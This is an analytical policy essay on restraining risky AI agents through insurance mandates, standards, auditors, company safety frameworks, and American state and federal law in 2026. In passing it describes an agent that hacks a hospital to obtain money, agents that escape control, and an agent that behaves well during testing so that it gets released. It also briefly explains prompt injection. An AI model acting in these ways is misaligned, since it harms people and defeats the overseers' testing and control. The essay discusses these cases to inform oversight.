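An insurance mandate could easily achieve very little. Trout describes a broad one that requires many AI developers and users to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, and lets insurers write exclusions. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes and learn about the other risks only as claims came in. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, and so would get no independent opinion of their agents.

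Trout's alternative would apply only to the few companies at the frontier and only to specified catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or failures across many agents at once. Each company would need a policy of around $2 billion or more from a financially strong insurer, and captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure) would not count.

No such policy exists yet. Insurers told Trout that they might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of this cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He therefore proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to set up a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, the government makes ordinary insurers cover the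 risk together, and developers would pay more. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford.

The developers would own the mutual, so competitors would be responsible for inspecting each other. Trout sees this as an advantage, since members know the technology and would share the cost of one another's accidents. Peer pressure has worked in other mutuals. But with only a few members, a mutual that refused to cover an agent would turn away one of its main owners, and the others might want lenient treatment for their own next release.

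Trout doesn't want insurance to stop development either, and calls halting it for lack of cover a "pyrrhic victory." His plan would make agents of doubtful safety more expensive to release and bring outside engineers into the companies. It would forbid a release only if the insurer refused cover, and he designs the scheme so that cover is normally available.

### The nuclear precedent

The best evidence for Trout's plan comes from nuclear power. Utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, specified who would be liable and committed government money to cover the largest losses. Insurers then formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for plants it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate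 with the safety findings of the federal regulator and the industry's safety institute.

The insurers also seem to have estimated the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The government's main study had estimated once in every 20,000 years. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean an accident every four years, and the government's rate one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

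This result is impressive, but an insurer may charge high premiums out of caution as well as because it understands the danger. Policy limits also protect the insurers from the worst losses, and after inflation the pool's maximum cover is not much higher than in 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the same plants, so the nuclear record can't show how well insurers would do without a regulator.

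CSIS adds that reactors are few, are at known sites and fail one at a time, whereas a flaw in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. This is a strong objection to copying the nuclear system for every business that uses AI. It is a weaker objection to Trout's mandate, because frontier developers are well known and far fewer than reactors, although the damage would still be hard to bound.

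### The cyber precedent

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurance to resemble cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches, ransomware attacks and similar incidents. They conclude that cyber insurers have tried for more than two decades to make their customers safer and have mostly failed.

One reason was poor data. Companies did not have to report most attacks and usually kept quiet to protect their reputations. The data insurers did collect went out of date as attackers changed their methods. Ransomware claims rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Many AI incidents are also easy to hide.

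Insurers also had trouble judging individual companies. They relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether the encryption was set up properly. Brokers and customers resisted anything more intrusive, and a competing insurer was usually willing to ask for less. So insurers mostly set premiums by revenue and industry. In the invented example above, the developer would pay the same premium with or without the monitoring system, so it would have no reason to buy it.

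An insurer that could inspect properly would still need to know what to demand. Cyber insurers often lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked, partly because of their own lawyers. These lawyers oversee investigations after an attack, and sometimes don't want a record of which defenses were missing, in case a plaintiff obtains it. There is even less agreement about how to make AI agents safe.

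Catastrophic losses are also hard to insure. Fire insurance works because few houses burn down at the same time. If thousands of companies use the same AI model, one defect can produce thousands of claims at once, so insurers sell small policies or none.

Schwarcz and Wolff think that insurers in this position will help customers limit their liability without reducing the risk. The insurers may provide lawyers and demand precautions that look good in court. This would worsen the problem Ramakrishnan worries about, because the insurer would be paying for advice on how to avoid creating evidence. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report incidents, which would also help insurers.

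Trout agrees that pricing will be hard, but says a government agency would struggle too, since most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. A mutual could at least borrow their engineers. An insurer that can't measure a company's overall risk can still require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. For agents, it could require defenses against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an agent that reads it. Even crude premiums based on a company's size would make it more expensive to release agents widely and quickly.

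He also views the cyber record more favorably. In 2017 the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, but cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums. He blames the pandemic for the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021, when criminals took advantage of the sudden move to remote work. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation if ransomware claims began rising in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say.

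More importantly, profits show only that insurers charged enough in total, which they could do without making any customer safer. Trout concedes that little can be learned from the overall figures about how well insurers priced individual companies. His point about crude premiums doesn't help much with agents whose safety is in doubt either, because if two developers of the same size pay the same premium, the one that can show its agent is safe gains nothing from having done the work.

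Trout's best answer is the design of his mandate. Cyber insurers used weak questionnaires because their customers could go elsewhere, but members of a compulsory mutual could not. The mandate would not resolve the shortage of data, the disagreement about safeguards or the possibility of one enormous loss.

### The market in 2026

Most existing insurance for agents is accidental. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is a July 2026 report by 37 authors from AIUC, insurers, brokers and AI companies. According to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, it found that over 90 percent of the agent risk insurers already carry may sit in ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. Before September 11, 2001, standard commercial policies similarly included terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and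 afterwards insurers excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

Insurers have begun to pull back from AI before any comparable disaster. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 excludes it from general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. CG 40 48 excludes it only from cover for harms such as defamation. CG 35 08 is for policies that cover a company's products and finished work. The office is now considering an exclusion for AI agents.

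CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that have filed for AI exclusions. It cites an April report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG, for example, said it had no plans to use its own. W.R. Berkley filed much broader wording that covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely mentioned AI.

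The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international research body, helps explain the retreat. It applied nine standard tests of insurability to generative AI and found that it fails three: the largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too large, and the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does. (CSIS lists the same three in its main discussion, but its summary of key judgments wrongly substitutes the frequency of losses for their average size.)

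A few specialist insurers are moving the other way. Armilla sells up to $25 million of AI cover per customer, and Munich Re and AIUC sell up to $50 million. AIUC covers agents specifically, and only after they pass its certification, which includes outside tests every quarter. This is close to the step-by-step process described above, but on a small scale. CSIS also notes that two leading insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, consider the current alarm exaggerated and expect a proper market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance over about 20 years.

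The developers themselves can buy very little insurance compared with what they might owe. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Insurers that specialize in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, although they have an interest in a high number. George Lewin-Smith, who runs one of these insurers, said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth."

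### Whom the retreat restrains

The exclusions mainly restrain businesses that use agents. A hospital or an accounting firm typically relies on the standard policies that insurers are changing. If its agent hurts someone, it can recover little from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit OpenAI's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. A cautious firm might keep its agents away from payments or patients, or not use them at all.

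Developers depend much less on insurance. They can pay many claims themselves or set up captive insurers, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The shortage of insurance evidently did not stop OpenAI, which released much more capable models in 2026 with visible cover of a few hundred million dollars at most.

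Lost sales could still push developers to make an agent easier to inspect if enough customers couldn't insure it. This is plausible, but there is little evidence of it yet. CSIS predicts that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI and says many businesses treat an uninsurable activity as a prohibited one, but it doesn't identify companies that have given up agents for this reason. Many exclusions will take effect only as policies come up for renewal.

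Exclusions are also a poor restraint because a business loses its cover however well it has tested its agent. An insurer that excludes AI has no money at stake in the agent's behavior and no reason to inspect it. If the business uses the agent anyway, there may be nobody able to compensate the people the agent harms. Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, has urged insurers not to exclude AI and says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if they do.

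Directors-and-officers insurance, which protects executives from personal liability, might have more effect on developers. According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a member of the White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances deny this cover over a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the September accord. Executives may well care more about their own savings than about a claim the company can easily pay. But the risk of losing cover would also give them a reason to prefer that nobody reported the problem.

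### Proposals for a federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, a promise that the government will pay losses above a certain level. It prefers the layered design of the Price-Anderson Act to the simpler 2002 terrorism insurance law, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* criticizes as a subsidy in practice. Under Price-Anderson, a nuclear operator's own insurance pays first. If losses exceed that insurance, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, and the government pays last. For AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests about $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. It describes private limits in the billions as achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry cooperates.

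The industry fund is the part most likely to restrain developers. If every developer had to help pay for one developer's catastrophe, each would have a reason to object when a competitor released an agent of doubtful safety. The government layer has the opposite effect because it takes over the losses that developers should fear most. Some businesses now move more slowly because they lack insurance cover. If Congress charged too little for the government backstop, the backstop would restore that cover and subsidize the riskiest agents.

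CSIS would accept that trade if it led to better inspection. It says it wants insurance to speed up AI adoption instead of unintentionally slowing it, and it recommends that governments license independent organizations to check AI systems for insurers. Fathom, the nonprofit that came up with the idea for these organizations, paid for the paper.

### Removal, enforcement and timing

No president can cancel a private insurance policy, but the insurer can decline to renew it. Insurers can also weaken their conditions to win customers, as cyber insurers did, even when political will hasn't changed. A compulsory scheme would be more stable, but a legislature would first have to pass it. Congress has kept renewing the Price-Anderson Act since 1957, most recently until 2065, through long periods when few politicians cared about reactor safety. The nuclear industry benefits from the act's backstop,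 so it has good reason to defend it. An AI mandate that also gave developers something they wanted might last in the same way.

An insurer can enforce restraints without a government agency. It can inspect, raise premiums or refuse a claim, and it risks its own money if it doesn't. This gives it considerable power over a business that must have insurance, but almost none over a developer rich enough to go without.

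Insurance is strongest on timing, because a good insurer examines an agent before covering it. But a policy normally lasts a year, and a developer may replace the underlying model several times in that year, so the insurer would need the right to inspect each new version. It would also need a test that distinguishes safe agents from doubtful ones, and insurers have not agreed on one.

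## Technical standards, auditors and companies' own safety frameworks

A technical standard is a written description of how to do something properly, such as wiring a building or testing software. Anyone can publish one, and it isn't binding by itself. But good standards for AI agents would help insurers decide which precautions to demand and help judges decide what a careful developer would have done. A regulator wouldn't have to write them.

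### How a voluntary document gains force

A customer can write a standard into a contract. A hospital might buy agents only from companies that hold a particular certificate, and cancel the contract if the certificate lapses. CSIS notes that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they are insured.

An insurer can charge more for cover, or refuse it, if a company doesn't follow the standard. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication normal in the 2010s. Schwarcz and Wolff are more pessimistic about cyber insurance, but the two views are compatible, because one precaution that is easy to check can spread while security in general stays poor.

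A court can treat a technical standard as evidence of the level of precaution it expects of a reasonable firm (the "standard of care"), even for companies that never agreed to follow it.

Finally, a legislature can refer to the standard in a statute instead of writing technical rules itself, which legislatures do slowly and often badly.

American fire codes rely on both insurance and law. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers founded, writes model rules that have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Governments almost always do, according to CSIS, because insurers grade each community on how strictly it enforces the rules and set their prices accordingly. A town council that lost interest in fire safety would therefore make insurance more expensive for its own voters. This is the most useful part of the precedent for AI, because the pressure continues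 even after politicians lose interest.

The fire insurance model will be hard to copy for AI. Fires were common, so insurers could learn from claims which buildings burned. CSIS compares covering AI today to selling fire insurance without knowing whether wood burns more easily than brick. Many insurers are excluding AI from coverage rather than studying it, and none charges a state's residents more because the state neglects AI safety. Developers also change their models almost weekly, according to Ball, while a building stays much as the inspector left it.

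### What the main standards ask of a developer

The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. A company that follows it assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out where a system could do harm, and measures and manages the risks. The framework doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, recommends the framework as one way to run a risk management program, and prefers such programs to compulsory outside audits.

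In early 2026, NIST began an initiative on the security of AI agents and how to establish who an agent is acting for. The agency's work has partly survived the change of president. Biden's order 14110 told NIST to write guidance on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Trump revoked the order, but his own 2025 AI Action Plan also recommended that NIST set standards in particular fields (Hadfield and Clark 2023, *Regulatory Markets*, updated text). Neither president required developers to meet the resulting standards.

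ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. To be certified, a company must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks that this management system exists and works.

AIUC-1, the standard behind AIUC's insurance, is written for agents. It combines checks on a company's safeguards with the quarterly outside tests AIUC requires, so the certificate depends partly on what the agent does. For now, it influences only companies that want AIUC's insurance or have customers who ask for the certificate.

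Europe has given standards the most formal role. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and European standards bodies fill in the details. A company that follows an officially recognized "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. But relying on standards can delay a law. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and the European Union has since postponed the duties the standards were meant to explain.

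### Checking the company or checking the agent

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly check how a company manages risk. The developer of the agent that broke into the hospital could have listed hacking as a risk, made someone responsible for it, run its planned tests and recorded the results. It could have held a valid ISO certificate without preventing the break-in.

A standard can instead test what the system does. China has a national standard of this kind for chatbots, described by Hadfield and Clark. Each developer must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. This is much easier to enforce than a requirement to manage risk responsibly, but a model could answer 25 of the 500 forbidden questions and still pass.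 That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or politically unwelcome answers, but it would be disastrous for an agent that broke into hospitals in 5 percent of its attempts to make money.

A test also shows only how an agent behaves during the test. Carlsmith's most worrying case is an agent that behaves well to pass, because release would serve its goals. Raising the pass mark doesn't help with such an agent. Good management might help a little, if it means someone watches the agent after release and has the authority to switch it off.

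### The case for private regulators

Hadfield, a law professor, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, think governments lack the technical skill to turn their aims into detailed requirements, while industry standards bodies have the skill but weren't elected to decide how much risk the public should bear. Large companies can also afford to take part in setting standards more than anyone else can. Hadfield and Clark note that industry groups supply 60 to 65 percent of the comments on draft accounting standards in the United States.

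Under one proposal, governments would set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would set detailed rules, monitor the company and penalize violations. Regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but any that failed to deliver the government's results could lose its license. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), argues that this differs from self-regulation because the government, not the company, decides the required results.

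Judging private regulators by their results should work best for frequent harms. A government can count the accidents of self-driving cars and see which regulator's customers have too many. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose the government wants the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 100,000, and a careless regulator approves an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year. After ten years, there is still about a 99 percent chance that the regulator's record will show no catastrophe.

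Hadfield and Clark rely on experts to address the risk that terrorists use AI to make biological weapons. A government panel would license red-teaming companies that could give "high confidence" that a model doesn't help terrorists do this, and would define that phrase. This is sensible, but it brings back the need for skilled government staff that private regulation was supposed to reduce. There may also be too few frontier developers to keep several competing regulators in business.

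Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper, would make the system voluntary and use his liability shield to attract developers. He argues that AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. A swindler's victims can't sue the phone company, and he thinks that holding developers liable for every misuse of intelligence would be like holding them liable for every misuse of civilization. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would set the first AI safety standards as they ruled on individual accidents.

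The analogy is weaker for agents than for chatbots, because an agent asked for money could decide to break into a hospital to get it, and a telephone can't make such decisions. A developer would lose Ball's protection for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, and the protection would not cover harm from a developer's own internal use of a model. OpenAI could therefore still be sued over the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own tests.

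Developers may choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if a certifier negligently approved a developer whose model then caused great harm, the government could revoke the certifier's license, and every developer it had certified would lose protection from lawsuits. A careful company would therefore avoid a certifier with careless customers. But there are so few frontier developers that revoking one license could expose half the industry to lawsuits at once. A commission might hesitate to do that even when AI safety was popular, and would probably hesitate more when it wasn't.

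Ball would have certifiers audit each company once a year, and he prefers to regulate companies rather than individual models because models change so quickly. That is practical, but it means auditors would again be checking how a company is managed. An annual audit can establish whether a developer usually tests its agents properly, but not whether the agent it releases the following month is safe.

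### What California enacted

California considered a version of Ball's exchange. Under an early draft of Senate Bill 813, the attorney general would have licensed private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators later dropped the presumption, according to the drafts summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). They then planned a state commission, but dropped that too. In August 2026, the Business Software Alliance welcomed the removal of the commission and of plans for the state to develop its own minimum and advanced safety standards.

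What remained of the bill passed easily. The Assembly approved it 67 to 6, and no senator voted against the final version, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. In his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, presented it as California taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. The release also calls the framework voluntary.

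The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations. Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations, but they may pay one to assess their systems, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An audited developer can use this as evidence in its defense, but it isn't immune from liability. The law also creates no liability merely for failing to meet a standard.

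The Business Software Alliance objected that this could make voluntary audits necessary in practice, since developers would want one in case they were sued. It asked for a clause preventing plaintiffs from using the lack of an audit by itself to prove negligence, but the enacted law has no such clause. For restraining risky agents, that pressure to get audited is the best thing about the law. The alliance's complaint about audit quality is stronger. The law doesn't require verifiers to have any minimum experience or record of success, so a developer could impress a jury with a poor audit.

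Newsom signed a companion law on auditors the same day. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits a company's AI controls for compliance with California law must register with the state from January 1, 2029. Auditors can't review their own work. They must follow recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist, list each deficiency, say what they couldn't examine, and keep their records for at least ten years. The law doesn't change developers' liability, but those records could make it easier to sue a developer that read about a fault and released the agent without repairing it. This gives developers a reason to repair faults, or to avoid commissioning audits.

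Legislators weakened this bill too. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired later still has a reason to be lenient.

Both laws also define an audit narrowly, as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. In an earlier draft of SB 813, the term also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard," according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The rules for auditors may therefore not cover a voluntary test of whether an agent would attack a hospital.

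The companies that signed the September accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. That is a year before California has to publish its criteria for verifiers and two years before auditors have to register, so the first auditors will largely decide for themselves what a proper audit is.

### Standards that companies write for themselves

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models and responding when they reach dangerous capabilities. It can be more specific than a general standard, because the company knows its models and can revise the plan as they improve. It can also include a promise to stop work on a model, which no standards body could impose.

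The best-known promise of this kind was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies on published risk reports and plans for future safety work.

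Such a condition means that the revised policy does not restrain a company in a close race, because nobody then has a significant lead. The old pledge would have been most valuable in that situation, since a close race is when a company is most tempted to release a doubtful agent. The argument for the condition, which has some merit, is that a careful company that stops alone does little good. Its competitors keep going, its customers move to them, and the least careful companies gain influence over the technology.

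The change also supports the broader objection that companies write these rules, largely judge their own compliance and relax the rules when they become expensive. Hadfield and Clark make a similar point about red-teaming, where managers and boards decide what counts as a good enough result. Outside auditors would help judge compliance, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can't object that the framework is too weak.

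A published framework still gives outsiders something to enforce. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe how they use national and international standards. A company can revise its framework, but it is legally required to follow the version in force. The drawback is that lawyers will prefer vague wording if they know the state may enforce it. Companies can also do more than they have promised, as when Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training after the agent incidents of 2026.

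### How standards hold up when interest falls

A president cannot repeal an ISO standard or a term in a private contract, so the greater risk is that the people who write and use them will weaken them. A standards committee can settle for what its largest members already do, customers can stop asking for a certificate, and a developer can rewrite its own framework whenever its leaders agree. California's laws are harder to undo because the legislature would have to act, but legislators weakened them considerably before passing them.

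Enforcement depends on someone outside the company who can see an audit's results and cares about them. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the company that paid for it. SB 813 requires verifiers to report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at each developer. A customer or insurer can insist on seeing an audit before signing a contract, but the public usually can't see it and may learn what the auditor found only through a lawsuit.

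The main advantage of standards over lawsuits is that they can take effect before an agent is released. But this works only if release depends on meeting the standard, and currently a frontier developer can usually release an agent without any certificate. Customers with enough buying power could require one by contract. Otherwise a legislature would have to require it, and in the United States the legislatures that have been willing to act on AI are state ones.

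## American state laws and the fight over federal preemption

State legislatures kept passing AI laws while Congress failed to agree on a comprehensive one. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, Broadband Breakfast reports. Only a few of these laws deal with catastrophic risk, but those few cover the companies that build the most capable agents.

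The case for relying on states is that their legislatures and attorneys general answer to different voters, so they are unlikely to all lose interest at the same time. Even one large state may be enough, because most leading American developers are based in California and none could easily give up its customers there. When California makes a company publish a safety plan, people in other states can read it too.

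Support for state laws also crosses party lines. In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress to oppose a freeze on state AI laws. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). One of the Republicans was Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill that the White House had called unfixable. A week later he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, as Broadband Breakfast reports, and he plans to reintroduce the bill. Utah voters may have had other reasons to choose him, but defying the White House on AI evidently didn't prevent him from winning.

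Having AI laws in several states offers more protection when the states make their decisions independently. If three states each had a 25 percent chance of weakening their AI law in a given year, and each decided separately, the chance of all three doing so that year would be only about 1.6 percent. But states copy one another, the same companies lobby all of them, and one federal statute could displace all their laws at once.

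### What the frontier laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, while smaller ones need only publish a simpler transparency report. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who report safety violations.

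Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company required to have a framework. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also let developers withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used only inside the company, so the state receives confidential summaries instead. This gap is significant because the attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's internal tests.

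The same amendments narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A developer may therefore not have to report an agent that escapes but hurts nobody, even though such near misses are the best warnings a state could get.

New York's RAISE Act also applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments bring the act into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the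 RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

New York, unlike California, has a new office that can write further rules for developers. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The state could respond to a new danger without passing another law, but a governor who had lost interest could leave the office idle.

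Illinois legislators passed a third frontier bill, SB 315, in the spring of 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a "closely related" frontier-safety statute.

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get permission before releasing an agent. Some earlier California proposals went further and included outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The laws that passed let a state penalize a developer that hides a danger or breaks its own published framework, but they don't let the state block an agent if the developer describes the danger accurately and the framework allows the release.

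### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act is the clearest case of a state backing down on AI regulation, although it covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and medical care, not agents that escape human control. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to the public. The original act had not yet taken effect, so no company ever had to comply with it.

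Polis had also signed the original law, and Democrats ran the state in both years, so a change of party can't explain the reversal. The lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department and pressure from local businesses may have contributed. Other states moved the opposite way. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it.

This is good evidence that states don't all lose interest at the same time, but it is less reassuring for anyone relying on a particular state. If California had retreated instead of Colorado, the only frontier AI law already in force would have been lost.

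### How Washington has tried to override the states

Congress can displace state laws because the Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over them. Supporters of preemption tried this twice in 2025. The first attempt was the ten-year moratorium in the budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 to 1 after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote. Later that year, Republican leaders considered putting preemption in the annual defense bill, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025), but that attempt also failed.

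Trump then signed executive order 14365 on December 11. An executive order can't preempt state law as a statute can. It can direct federal agencies, but it can bind states only where the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president that power. The order therefore relied on lawsuits and federal funding.

The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. The department was the only agency to meet the order's March 11 deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute.

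Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose money from a $42.5 billion federal broadband program, though only the funds meant for purposes other than building networks. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. By June, the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

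In March the White House asked Congress to pass a statute that would stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when someone else uses their product to break the law. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, told AP that such a statute could also override parts of Texas's AI law, even though Texas has a Republican governor.

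The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, tried another route on July 1, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under its theory, federal law already overrides an act like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law, so judges would have to decide whether the interpretation was right. Even so, a company could cite the statement in court, and legislators might drop a bill to avoid a legal fight.

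### From a three-year freeze to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. These federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

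The freeze would have covered more than the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said it would also displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its broad preemption made it harmful on balance.

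The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing new substantive obligations on AI developers, but only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" makes it unclear whether the ban covers SB 53, which is older than the bill. But the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, and a ban on enforcing state laws would make little sense if it didn't apply to existing ones.

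The bill lists four things that states could still do. Lawyers call these provisions savings clauses:

- States could keep generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. Public nuisance law is an example, so California could probably continue that part of its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.
- States could regulate businesses and people that use AI. A state could forbid a hospital to connect an agent to patient monitors, but this clause would not let it tell the developer how to train, test or release the agent.
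- States could protect minors from harm by AI systems, for example by requiring age checks or restricting content that encourages self-harm.
- States could set rules for the AI systems that their own governments buy and use.

The clauses don't mention ordinary lawsuits by injured people. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the June draft expressly spared "common-law remedies." Negligence law applies to everyone, so the first clause would probably protect it. But if a jury found a developer negligent partly because it skipped an outside audit, the developer could argue that the verdict amounts to a new state requirement to hire auditors, which the bill forbids.

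Read literally, the bill also leaves room for a state to ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous agent, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. California and New York have no such ban, and a developer would certainly argue that one conflicted with the federal system. A state would also struggle to enforce a ban if it couldn't require the developer to share any test results.

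### What the states would get in return

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't give any state official that power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and people who willfully violated one could go to prison.

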